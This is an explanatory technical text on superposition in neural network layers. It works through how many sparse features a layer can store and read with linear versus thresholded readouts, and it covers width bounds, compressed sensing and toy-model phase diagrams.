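Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The layer stores the first as $+1$ and the second as $-1$, so the activation is $h = z_1 - z_2$. A ReLU applied to $h$ reads out the first feature, and a ReLU applied to $-h$ reads out the second. The best linear readouts are $p + h/2$ for the first and $p - h/2$ for the second. The table leaves out the constant $p$, which is small when features are rare.

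| Features present | Activation $h$ | ReLU readouts | Best linear readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 and 1 | −0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The ReLU readout fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability $p^2$, so its mean squared error on each feature is $p^2$. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so the unexplained share of the variance is $p/(1-p)$, or 11 per cent at $p = 0.1$ and 1 per cent at $p = 0.01$.

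The linear readout is wrong by a half whenever exactly one feature is present. Rarer features make these errors rarer too, but they reduce the variance of the features in the same proportion. The squared correlation between $z_1$ and $h$ is

$$\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac12,$$

so the best linear readout explains exactly half the variance at any sparsity.

The alternative to overlapping two features is to store one exactly and drop the other. If the readout of the dropped feature is always 0, the total squared error is $p$, compared with $2p^2$ for the overlapping pair, so overlapping has the lower error when $p$ is below one half. A fairer comparison sets the readout of the dropped feature to its average, $p$, which lowers the error to $p(1-p)$. Overlapping with a ReLU readout then has the lower error only when $p$ is below one third.

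### Three features in two dimensions

For three directions at 120 degrees, a ReLU also makes all three readouts exact when only one feature is present. This works at any strength, because a French value of 0.2 scales all three readouts by 0.2. When two features are present at equal strength, their readouts are still half their true value. When all three are equally present, their readouts still cancel to zero, so the error grows without limit as their common value grows.

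How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present independently on 5 per cent of inputs, about 95 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain only one. The ReLU readout then leaves 2.8 per cent of the variance unexplained, while any linear readout leaves at least a third.

Both examples rely on overlaps that are never positive. When one feature is present, every other readout is zero or negative, and a ReLU can set it to zero without a bias. By a classical result in geometry, at most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can have no positive overlap between any two of them, which is 8,192 directions in the example layer. A layer of this size with a million features must have some positive overlaps, so it needs a bias or a cut-off.

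### Why small errors ruin a linear readout

A linear readout passes some interference on to every feature, present or absent. In the example layer the squared error of one tied readout averages $k/d$, or 0.0122. That is small next to a squared signal of 1, but only 50 readouts have a signal and all million have the error. The total is

$$m\cdot\frac{k}{d} = 1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{50}{4096} \approx 12{,}200,$$

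against a total squared signal of 50. Setting every readout to zero would give an error of only 50, so the tied readout is 244 times worse than reading nothing.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, considers a looser standard for single features, under which a feature is "almost linearly readable" if a linear function can retrieve its intensity up to some noise. Each feature in the example layer arguably meets that standard, with a typical error of 0.11 on a signal of 1. But each feature is present on only one input in 20,000, so its variance is 0.00005, and the variance of the noise is 244 times as large.

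Changing the readout vectors cannot fix this. The layer maps a list of $m$ values to $d$ numbers, so there are at least $m-d$ independent ways to change the list without changing the activation vector at all. A linear readout loses all the variation in those $m-d$ directions. When the features are independent and have equal variance, the list varies by the same amount in every direction, so the share of the variance that any linear readout leaves unexplained is at least

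$$\frac{m-d}{m} = 1-\frac{d}{m}.$$

This gives one half for two features in one dimension, one third for three features in two dimensions, and 99.6 per cent for the example layer. The best linear readout for that layer shrinks every output by a factor of about 244, nearly to zero, which reduces the total squared error from 12,200 to 49.8.

The floor doesn't depend on $k$ or $p$, so sparsity does not lower it. Overlapping the features doesn't lower it either, since giving 4,096 features a dimension each and reading the average for all the others leaves exactly the same share unexplained.

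For the same reason, a poor linear fit is weak evidence that a layer does not store a feature. Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, a linear readout they train on examples. Shi and colleagues point out that the probe can score badly even when a nonlinear readout would recover the feature accurately. If the researcher adds a cut-off to the probe and uses it only to detect whether the feature is present, it becomes a thresholded readout and the floor no longer applies.

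The floor also assumes that features vary independently. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies features that occur together, such as the words "December" and "Christmas" in web text. If a few patterns of co-occurrence account for most of the variation, a linear readout can keep those patterns and lose little. Interference is then partly useful, because "December" is evidence for "Christmas" and their overlap raises the "Christmas" readout. Interference outside the main patterns still causes false positives, which a ReLU with a negative bias can remove.

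### A cut-off at half the signal

Suppose every present feature has value 1, and a threshold outputs 1 for any readout above one half and 0 otherwise. The estimate for a typical input, which treats interference as roughly normal with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/d}$, gives about 3 false positives per input on average in the example layer. Missed features are much rarer, at about one in every 8,000 inputs, because each input has only 50 features that could be missed.

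The normal approximation is exact when the entries of every direction are drawn from a normal distribution, as in *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). For a fixed activation vector $h$, the readouts of the absent features are then independent normal values with standard deviation $\lVert h\rVert/\sqrt d$. The number of false positives varies between inputs like a count of rare independent events, so when the average is 3, about 5 per cent of inputs have none.

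Solving the same estimate's limit on $k$ for the width gives $d \ge 8k\ln m$, or about 5,500 dimensions for the example layer's features. This width is sufficient because a normal variable exceeds its mean by $t$ standard deviations with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2}$. The threshold of one half is $\tfrac12\sqrt{d/k}$ standard deviations above the mean, so an input has at most $m\,e^{-d/(8k)}$ false positives on average, which is 1 or less at that width. The bound is somewhat loose. At 4,096 dimensions it allows 36 false positives, while the normal distribution gives 3, and about 4,500 dimensions are enough to reduce the average calculated from the normal distribution to 1.

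Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a version that does not rely on the normal approximation. It takes any fixed set of $k$ active features with values between −1 and 1 and draws the directions at random. For a readout tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, all $m$ readouts are within $\varepsilon$ of their true values with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

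$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$ this is $8k\ln(2m/\delta)$. The example layer would take about 7,650 dimensions to reach a failure rate of 1 per cent. Vompa also simulated layers with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials at each setting. As failures became rare, their frequency approached the normal estimate.

Solving the estimate for the number of features shows how many a layer of fixed width can hold. The table gives the number of features in 4,096 dimensions at which inputs average one false positive, using the normal distribution and a cut-off of one half.

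| Active features $k$ | Typical interference | Number of features $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.070 | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| 30 | 0.086 | 3.9 × 10⁸ |
| 40 | 0.099 | 4.8 × 10⁶ |
| 50 | 0.110 | 3.3 × 10⁵ |
| 80 | 0.140 | 5,800 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 1,500 |

The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with $d/k$, so reducing the number of active features $k$ from 50 to 20 multiplies it by about seven million, while a packing count would not change.

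Overlapping stops being useful when too many features are active. In the bottom row, with 100 active features, the cut-off can handle only about 1,500 overlapping features, while 4,096 features could each have a perpendicular direction and not interfere. Perpendicular directions do better whenever the cut-off can handle fewer than $d$ overlapping features. With the cut-off at one half, this happens once about 84 features are active.

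### Where to put the cut-off

The best cut-off is above one half, because each input gives a million chances for a false positive and only 50 for a miss. Raising the cut-off to 0.62 in the example layer lowers the average number of false positives per input from 3 to 0.01 and raises the average number of misses to about 0.013, so roughly one input in 40 has any error. At this cut-off the same layer could hold about 100 million features before an average input had one false positive, compared with 330,000 at one half.

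Li and colleagues work out how much width this saves. With the cut-off at one half, the condition $d > 8k\ln(m-k)$ turns out to be sharp. As $k$ and $m/k$ grow, a layer slightly wider than this almost always reads every feature correctly, and a layer slightly narrower almost never does. With the best single cut-off for all features, the threshold drops to

$$d \approx 2k\left(\sqrt{\ln k}+\sqrt{\ln(m-k)}\right)^2,$$

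which is about 3,200 dimensions for the example layer. If $\ln k$ is tiny compared with $\ln m$, the formula approaches $2k\ln m$, a quarter of the original estimate. The lasso, which estimates all the features jointly, needs about $2k\ln(m-k)$, or 1,400 dimensions here. A cut-off that examines each readout separately is therefore within a factor of about 2.3 of it.

These widths apply to typical inputs. Garg and colleagues prove that a ReLU does not help when the readout has to work on every sparse input.

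### Training with and without a ReLU

The calculations so far assume random directions and a hand-chosen cut-off. Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks would learn overlapping directions and a suitable bias on their own. They trained small networks to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and reconstruct them. Each feature was zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error weighted by importance, with each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before it.

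*Toy Models of Superposition* compared two networks that had five dimensions to store 20 features. Both used tied readouts with a bias, but only one applied a ReLU at the end. The linear network stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and ignored the other 15, whatever the sparsity. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the probability $p$ that a feature was active fell, in steps down to 0.001, the ReLU network began to store further features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, starting with the less important features. At the lowest values of $p$, all 20 features overlapped with others, some of the overlaps were positive and the biases had become negative. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

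The loss function explains the difference. Feature directions in these networks can have any length. For the linear network, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\lVert a_i\rVert^2\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(a_j\cdot a_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum falls as the network stores more features. The second penalises every overlap, whether positive or negative, by enough that storing more than $d$ features never pays.

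For the ReLU network the loss is an average over inputs with different numbers of active features. With 20 features and $p = 0.01$, about 91 per cent of the inputs that have any active feature have exactly one. If that feature has value 1, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert a_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_j\cdot a_i+b_j)^2 ,$$

where $b_i$ is the bias of feature $i$. A negative overlap now costs nothing, and neither does a positive overlap smaller than the size of the bias. Inputs with several active features still carry a penalty, but they become rarer as $p$ falls.

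Correlated features reduce the gap between linear and ReLU networks. Prieto and colleagues trained both on 12 features with a cyclic pattern of correlation, like that between the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network learned the same arrangement as the linear one, a circle that follows the correlations. With six to ten dimensions, enough for the 12 features to form opposite pairs, it arranged them that way and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

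### What the bias costs

A bias subtracts the same amount from a true signal as from interference. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks often arranged five features in two dimensions as a regular pentagon. When one feature has value 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the two features further away read −0.81. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes all four errors, but it also lowers the true feature's readout to 0.69. The trained networks had longer feature directions, which made up for this loss. In this example, the extra length in effect multiplies the remaining 0.69 by 1.45, which restores the value 1.

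The correction is exact for only one feature value. In the pentagon, a feature with value 0.5 gives 0.28 after the bias and rescaling, and one with a value below 0.31 becomes 0. The distortion is larger in the example layer because there is more interference to remove. If all present features have value 1, subtracting 0.43 from every readout, applying a ReLU and multiplying by 1.76 brings the total squared error to about 2. The same operation turns a value of 0.5 into 0.12 and a value of 2 into 2.8.

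The main loss is of weak features. According to Vompa, a single cut-off can separate present from absent features only if the weakest present value, minus the interference on it, exceeds the largest readout of any absent feature. In the example layer, at least one of the million absent readouts exceeds 0.5 on about 95 per cent of inputs. A present feature with value 0.3 falls below a cut-off of 0.5 about 97 per cent of the time, and lowering the cut-off enough to catch it would produce thousands of false positives.

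Strong features cause the opposite problem, because a fixed bias suits only one level of interference. If one of the 50 active features has value 10, the typical interference rises to 0.19, and the cut-off at one half lets through about 4,400 false positives instead of 3.

Transformers normally rescale the activation vector to a standard length before a layer reads it. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of signal to interference, as Vompa notes, but it changes what a fixed bias removes. The strong feature makes the vector about 1.7 times as long, so after rescaling, a cut-off of 0.5 acts like one of 0.86 on the original values. The readout again gives about 3 false positives, and it now misses about a quarter of the 49 ordinary features.

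### Is a ReLU necessary?

Roe and Goldstein, in the LessWrong post *Alternative Models of Superposition*, stored many features in two dimensions without a ReLU. They trained a linear network on 100 features. Each example had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1, and the loss counted only the error on that feature. More than 99 per cent of examples also contained at least one other feature, at a value of at most 0.1. The network gave all 100 features a direction. For 31 of them, activating the feature alone made its own readout the largest of the hundred. When only the target feature was present during training, more than 50 features passed this test.

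Roe and Goldstein use the result to dispute the assumptions that the number of nearly perpendicular directions limits the number of features and that superposition depends on a nonlinear function applied to each readout separately. They say they spent about 30 hours on the experiments and are not confident in the findings.

Choosing the largest readout works because it compares readouts with each other. When all directions have equal length, a feature's readout of itself is always larger than its neighbours' readouts, even if only slightly. If 100 directions were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would be 3.6 degrees apart, and a feature with value 1 would give its neighbours readouts of 0.998. The largest readout would still identify the right feature as long as the other features added almost no interference. But an ordinary reconstruction loss would be very high, because about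 half of the absent features would have positive readouts, many of them close to 1.

One commenter on the post, who had tried a similar loss at the research organisation Apollo, objected that ignoring inactive features made the task unrealistically easy. Another pointed out that Elhage and colleagues made their claim about linear networks only for reconstruction loss. Roe and Goldstein had themselves suggested that choosing the target inside the loss could act as a hidden nonlinearity. They replied that the setting is different, but that real models may also have effective ways of handling a lot of interference. Part of their motivation was that language models train with a loss that depends only on the probability of the correct next token.

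That comparison fits the output of a language model better than its middle layers. At the output, one token has to score higher than all the others. In a middle layer with 50 active features, a maximum would find only one of them, and the neurons that depend on the other 49 would still have to separate them from a million absent features.

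## How wide must a layer be if every sparse input has to be read correctly?

If one linear readout has to work on every sparse input, the width it needs grows almost with the square of the number of active features, $k$, and adding a bias and a ReLU does not help. With a cut-off, about 5,500 dimensions are enough for a million features with 50 active, but only on most inputs. The near-quadratic growth is the most serious limit on the claim that nonlinear readout sets a layer's capacity, though it applies only to readouts that treat each feature separately. Decoders that work out all the features jointly need a width proportional to $k$, but a single network layer probably cannot run one.

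### Storing a feature linearly and reading it linearly

Garg and colleagues split the idea that networks store features linearly into two claims. Linear representation is the additive model of the activation vector. Linear accessibility means that each feature $i$ also has a fixed readout vector $b_i$ whose inner product with the activation vector is within $\varepsilon$ of $z_i$ on every allowed input. Elhage and colleagues had treated accessibility as a consequence of representation. Steering a model by adding a feature direction to its activations relies only on representation, but a linear probe relies on accessibility, as does a neuron in the next layer that has to pick out one feature.

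The response of readout $i$ to feature $j$ is $b_i\cdot a_j$. These responses form an $m\times m$ matrix, with each readout's response to its own feature on the diagonal. The readout works on every $k$-sparse input only if the diagonal entries are close to 1 and no $k$ off-diagonal entries in the same row add up to more than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value.

The overlaps between feature directions, $a_i\cdot a_j$, appear in this table only when the readout is tied, so they don't by themselves determine whether a layer's features are readable. In the construction with nearly parallel feature directions, a feature's readout vector can be almost perpendicular to its own direction. However, if the feature directions have cosines of about 0.9 with each other, the proof uses 256 times the width that nearly perpendicular directions need. Such arrangements also need long vectors, because if no feature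 direction or readout vector is longer than 1, the cosine between a feature's direction and its readout vector must be at least $1-\varepsilon$.

### Why the width grows with the square of k

One half of the result is the construction with a tied readout and random directions whose overlaps all stay below $\varepsilon/k$. Using $\varepsilon/k$ as the tolerance on overlap in the width formula for random directions gives

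$$d = \frac{4k^2\ln m}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the example layer's million features and 50 active, with an accepted error of one half, this is about 553,000 dimensions.

The other half shows that no choice of feature directions and readout vectors can do much better. It has three steps.

1. Suppose some row of the table has $2k$ off-diagonal entries larger than $\varepsilon/k$ in size. At least $k$ of them have the same sign. An input with exactly those $k$ features active gives the absent feature $i$ a readout larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, when it should be 0. A working readout therefore has fewer than $2k$ large entries in every row.
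2. The table has rank at most $d$, because it is a product of two matrices with $d$ rows each. A theorem by Noga Alon limits how low the rank of such a table can be when its diagonal entries are close to 1 and all others are small. If $d$ is too small, every group of $r$ features contains a pair with a large entry between them.
3. Draw a line between every two features that have a large entry between them. Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, gives the smallest possible number of lines when no group of $r$ points is free of them. With $r = m/(4k+1)$, there are at least $2km$ lines. Each line stands for at least one large entry, so some row has at least $2k$ of them, which contradicts the first step.

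In the example layer, $r$ is about 4,975, and there would be at least 100 million lines. Turán's theorem is needed because Alon's theorem alone guarantees only one interfering pair, and the bound would then not depend on $k$.

Alon's theorem is also where the square comes from. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) gives a simple form of it for a symmetric $n\times n$ table with ones on the diagonal and all other entries at most $\delta$ in size:

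$$d \ge \frac{n}{1+\delta^2(n-1)} .$$

This is the Welch bound solved for $d$. When $n$ is large it approaches $1/\delta^2$, and with $\delta = 1/k$ that is $k^2$. The stronger form adds a logarithm of $n$ by raising every entry to a power, which shrinks small entries much faster than it increases the rank. The complete lower bound is

$$d \ge C_\varepsilon\,\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{m}{k}$$

for some constant $C_\varepsilon$ that depends on the accepted error. It differs from the construction only by that constant and a factor of about $\ln k$.

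### A bias and a ReLU do not lower the requirement

Garg and colleagues then consider an easier task. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and its readout only has to be above a threshold when the feature is present and at or below it otherwise. Each feature can have its own threshold. Their Theorem 12 shows that the same lower bound holds, up to a constant, when $k<\sqrt m$.

The proof changes only in its first step. We can rescale every readout vector so that a feature's response to itself is 1. The threshold must then be below 1, or the readout would miss the feature when it appears alone. If $k$ other features each add more than $1/k$ to an absent feature's readout, together they push it above 1 and cause a false positive. If each instead subtracts more than $1/k$, $k-1$ of them nearly cancel the signal of a present feature.

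Their Corollary 13 extends this to activation functions. An increasing function never reverses the order of two numbers, so if the output after a bias and such a function is positive exactly when the feature is present, the linear readout must already have been higher on every input with the feature than on every input without it. A threshold on the linear readout would work equally well, so Theorem 12 applies. The argument also covers GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, because its output is positive exactly when its input is. It does not cover gated units, which multiply two linear readouts.

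The theorem doesn't specify its constant, so it cannot give the width a particular layer needs. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) set the constants to 1 in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* and calculate that a million features with 100 active need about 20,000 dimensions for linear recovery and 920 for nonlinear recovery. With 50 active, the same convention gives about 6,300 and 500. These figures show only how the formulas scale.

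For the example layer's features, the argument behind the Welch bound rules out any width below about 2,400, whatever the feature directions, readout vectors and thresholds. The argument applies to the table of responses if we allow for the few large entries each row may have. A width of 16,384 is enough, using the sets of perpendicular bases in which the overlaps between bases all equal $1/\sqrt d$. At that width, such a set has 134 million directions with overlaps of at most 1/128. Fifty active features then add at most 0.39 to any readout, so a cut-off at one half is right on every input.

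The smallest sufficient width for every input with 50 active features is therefore between 2,400 and 16,384. The 553,000 figure comes from choosing directions at random. For the number of features people usually attribute to language models, choosing directions well reduces the required width far more when every input must be read correctly than when only typical inputs must be, because random directions are already close to the best possible for typical inputs.

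### Most inputs and every input

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for the tied readout with a bias and a ReLU. With unit-length directions and yes-or-no features, the readout works for every input with at most $k$ active features exactly when, for each feature, the sizes of its $k$ largest positive overlaps and its $k-1$ most negative overlaps add up to less than 1. The positive overlaps determine how negative the bias must be, and the negative ones determine how much of the signal can be cancelled. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, this condition almost certainly holds up to $k=6$, whereas the coherence condition guarantees only 4. They also prove that when each feature is active independently at random, well-spread directions allow an average of up to order $d/\ln m$ active features.

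The two regimes differ by a factor of about $k$, which for random directions comes from the number of possible sets of active features. Vompa's bound, $d\ge 2k\ln(2m/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, gives a width at which random directions fail on a fixed set of active features with probability at most $\delta$. To rule out failure on every set, $\delta$ has to be smaller than one divided by the number of sets. The example layer has about $3\times10^{235}$ sets, and the natural logarithm of that number is 542, so with an error of one half the required width rises to about 223,000. In general, the logarithm of the number of sets is about $k\ln(m/k)+k$, which supplies the second factor of $k$.

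That figure is lower than 553,000 because it comes from bounding the total overlap of whole sets of features instead of requiring every single overlap to be small. Random directions can't do much better, because below about 170,000 dimensions, activating the 50 features that overlap most with a typical feature is enough to raise its readout above one half. Li and colleagues prove the corresponding scaling for units that detect whether two given features are both present. With random directions and a fixed threshold, a width of order $k^2\ln m$ is necessary and sufficient for such units to be right on every input.

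Training minimises an average loss, so it does not directly push a network to handle all $3\times10^{235}$ combinations, nearly all of which the network will never encounter. Vompa therefore treats the guarantee for a fixed input as the one relevant to networks. But real inputs are not random draws. In Vompa's example, a text about Christmas in July, a network has to read a familiar feature in an unfamiliar combination. The requirement for a layer that works on natural text lies somewhere between the guarantee for a fixed input and the guarantee for every input, and neither theorem determines where.

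### Sparse optimisation needs a width proportional to k

Compressed sensing avoids the square by using a different decoder, such as basis pursuit, which chooses the list of values $z'$ by solving

$$\min_{z'} \sum_i |z'_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i z'_i a_i = h .$$

With suitable feature directions, including random ones, a width of order $k\ln(m/k)$ is enough to recover every $k$-sparse list of $m$ feature values exactly. For a million features with 50 active, $k\ln(m/k)$ is about 500.

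This works because the directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, which means that any combination of up to $2k$ directions has a length close to that of its list of values. The difference between two $k$-sparse lists has at most $2k$ nonzero values, so two different lists cannot produce the same activation vector. The overlap between two individual directions can still be far larger than $1/(2k)$. Other features' contributions act as noise in a linear readout, but basis pursuit accounts for them because its answer must reproduce the whole vector.

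On typical inputs the advantage over a simple readout shrinks to a constant factor. Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, compared the lasso with a method that keeps the $k$ largest tied readouts. When there is no noise and all active values are equal, the simple method needs about four times the lasso's width. The lasso helps most when weak features must be found among strong ones. If the square of the weakest active value is a quarter of the average square, the simple method's required width quadruples, to about 22,000 dimensions in the example, while the lasso's stays the same.

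Noise narrows the difference further. Fletcher and colleagues prove that if noise in the activation vector has as much energy as the signal, even searching every possible set fails below about $2k\ln(m-k)$ dimensions, or 1,430 in the example. Keeping the largest readouts works at about 11,000 dimensions.

### Can one network layer carry out sparse optimisation?

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder made of a single linear map followed by a nonlinear function applied to each output always makes some error on inputs with two or more active features, even at widths where compressed sensing recovers every value exactly. The numbers going into the nonlinear function can vary in only $d$ independent ways, which is too few to produce every sparse list of feature values correctly. Corollary 13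 gives the width the encoder needs when it only has to detect which features are present.

Optimisation algorithms get past this limit by repeating a step. Each step estimates the features with a thresholded readout, computes the activation vector those features would produce, subtracts it from the real one and reads the remainder to correct the estimates. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement algorithms of this kind over several layers. A full version is implausible for the example because one step needs a million thresholded readouts, and a standard layer reading a 4,096-dimensional stream has 16,384 neurons. A network could still run a partial version that corrects only a few thousand important features, perhaps with each layer removing some interference before the next one reads. Neither proof shows that trained models do this.

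When researchers use a sparse autoencoder to read a layer's features, reading in several steps can work better than reading in one, but the gain depends on the method. Vompa replaced the activations at one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B with reconstructions that used 32 features per input. The model's loss rose by 0.100 with a one-step encoder and by 0.041 with matching pursuit, which finds one feature at a time and subtracts it. A third method, which corrects all the estimates together, did worse than the one-step encoder, raising the loss by 0.132 after 16 steps. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely strong features in language models, which matching pursuit can remove first.

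Repetition also needs accurate feature directions. On synthetic data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that when they supplied the true directions, optimising separately for each input recovered the features almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from the training data. With directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, optimisation did not recover them as well.

### Information content is not the limit

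Specifying which 50 of a million features are active takes $\log_2\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{50}$, or about 780 bits. The example layer has 4,096 coordinates, so each would need to carry only about a fifth of a bit. According to Shi and colleagues, if each coordinate lies between $-R$ and $R$ and a decoder can distinguish values $\Delta$ apart, $d$ coordinates carry at most $d\log_2(1+2R/\Delta)$ bits. Even with only three distinguishable levels per coordinate, 4,096 coordinates can carry about 6,500 bits.

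Noise changes the conclusion only if it is very strong. *The Price of Sparsity* (2025) uses a bound in which the number of measurements must exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of possible sets divided by $\tfrac12\log(1+\text{SNR})$, where SNR is the ratio of signal energy to noise energy. This number exceeds 4,096 dimensions only if the noise has more than three times the energy of the signal. Storing the strengths of the 50 features would take a few hundred more bits at modest precision.

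Li and colleagues mention a construction that needs far fewer stored numbers than the lower bound for linear readout. If the features are numbered and $l$ runs over the active ones, the polynomial $\prod_{l}(y-l)^2$ is 0 at the number of every active feature and at least 1 at every other whole number. Its value at any given $y$ is a weighted sum of its coefficients, so a single thresholded readout can detect any feature from $2k$ stored numbers, here 100, on every input. The code is useless in practice because some coefficients can reach about $10^{600}$, while the difference between present and absent can be as small as 1. It does not contradict Theorem 12, which assumes that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions. The quadratic width requirement comes from combining that assumption with a separate readout for each feature.

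### Widths for a million features with 50 active

The table gives widths for yes-or-no features. "Cut-off" means a tied readout with a threshold at one half.

| Readout and directions | Inputs | Width | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, random directions | Most | 5,500 | Estimate; 7,650 proved for a failure rate of 1 per cent |
| Cut-off, random directions | Every | 553,000 | Proved sufficient, by limiting every overlap |
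| Cut-off, random directions | Every | 223,000 | Proved sufficient, by counting sets; an estimate puts the minimum near 170,000 |
| Cut-off, specially arranged directions | Every | 16,384 | Proved sufficient |
| Any linear readout with a bias and an increasing activation function | Every | 2,400 | Proved necessary, not known to be sufficient |
| Basis pursuit, random directions | Most | 990 | Estimate from a theorem for large $k$ and $m$, without noise |
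| Basis pursuit, random directions | Every | 500 times a constant | Order of growth proved, constant unspecified |

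## How do importance, frequency and co-occurrence decide which features are stored?

A trained network stores a feature when doing so reduces the loss more than the extra interference increases it. It can therefore leave features out long before it runs out of nearly perpendicular directions. The widths calculated so far are for a layer that represents all million features, which training doesn't require. Training lowers an average error, in which a feature counts according to how often it occurs and how heavily the loss weights its errors.

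### Two features and one dimension

Suppose a layer has one dimension and two yes-or-no features. Feature $i$ has importance $I_i$ (the weight of its squared error in the loss) and is present with probability $p_i$. The two features are present together with probability $q$.

If the layer stores them as an opposite pair and reads them with a ReLU, it makes an error only when both are present, and the loss is then $I_1+I_2$. If the layer instead stores only feature 1, it loses $I_2$ whenever feature 2 is present. Sharing the dimension is better than dropping feature 2 if

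$$q\,(I_1+I_2) < I_2\,p_2 .$$

The left side is the cost of interference, and the right side is the loss that storing feature 2 saves. Dividing both sides by $p_2$ gives

$$\frac{q}{p_2} < \frac{I_2}{I_1+I_2}.$$

The fraction on the left is the share of feature 2's occurrences in which feature 1 is also present. It must be smaller than feature 2's share of the total importance.

If the features are independent, $q = p_1p_2$ and the condition becomes $p_1 < I_2/(I_1+I_2)$. The frequency of feature 2 cancels because the loss avoided and the loss added are both proportional to it. With equal importances, the threshold is one half, as before. If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, feature 1 has to be present on fewer than 1 input in 11. If feature 2 is a hundredth as important, the limit is 1 in 101.

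If the features are mutually exclusive, like "is written in French" and "is written in German" for a short text, $q$ is zero. Sharing then adds no error and is the better choice no matter how unimportant feature 2 is.

If the features always occur together, $q = p_1 = p_2$ and the condition reduces to $I_1 < 0$, which is impossible. Features stored in opposite directions would cancel every time they occurred. The layer can instead store both features along the same direction. With two vectors of length $1/\sqrt2$, each readout is the average of the two values. The readouts are exact when both features are present or both are absent, and both are one half when only one feature is present.

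The table compares the three options for two equally important and equally frequent features. It gives the total loss as a multiple of the loss from dropping one feature, assuming no bias.

| Share of one feature's occurrences that include the other | Drop one | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mutually exclusive) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
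| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 (always together) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Opposite directions are best for two features that coincide on less than a third of their occurrences, and a single shared direction is best when they coincide more often. These arrangements have overlaps of $-1$ and $+1$, which are equally bad under a packing bound even though either can be the best choice.

### Dedicated, shared or dropped

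Elhage and colleagues tested how importance and frequency affect storage by training small ReLU networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1, and varied the importance of the other from 0.1 to 10 and the frequency of both from always active to active on 1 per cent of inputs. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The phase diagram (a map of which solution appears at which setting) has three regions. The feature of varying importance has the dimension to itself in one region, shares it in another, and has no direction in the third.

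The boundaries between the regions are sharp. Each arrangement has a loss that changes smoothly with importance and frequency, and the best arrangement switches where another's loss becomes lower. The optimal weights therefore change abruptly at a boundary, while the lowest achievable loss stays continuous.

The feature values in these experiments were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which reduces the error from cancellation. When both features are present, the squared error on each averages 1/6, compared with 1/3 for a dropped feature. Without a bias, the condition for sharing becomes $q(I_1+I_2) < 2I_2p_2$. With importances of 1 and 0.1, independent features can share if the more important one is active on fewer than about 18 per cent of inputs.

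A second diagram covers three features in two dimensions. The extra feature may be dropped, replace one of the others, form an opposite pair with one of them, or get its own dimension while the other two form a pair. Here too, the calculated and trained solutions changed abruptly from one arrangement to another.

Shi and colleagues point out that the trained diagrams show the solutions training reached, which may not be the best ones, and that the calculated diagrams compare only a few hand-picked candidates. Tom McGrath, in a comment published with the original paper, calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension without a bias and found a region the candidates had missed. When both features are important and often active, the best weights point them in nearly the same direction, even though the features are independent. If both are always active, this arrangement has a loss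 of 1/12, while dropping one feature or pointing them in opposite directions gives 1/3. A bias would remove the advantage, because dropping one feature and setting its readout to its average also gives a loss of 1/12.

Changing one feature's frequency also moves the directions of the others. Five equal features in two dimensions, each active on 5 per cent of inputs, form a regular pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Below a certain frequency, the other four formed two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the model stopped storing the rare feature.

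Networks sometimes drop the most frequent features rather than the rarest. Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, found this in networks trained to represent five equally important features of unequal frequency in two dimensions. Jain had no explanation, but commenters suggested that a frequent feature takes up too much space and that the bias can partly make up for its absence.

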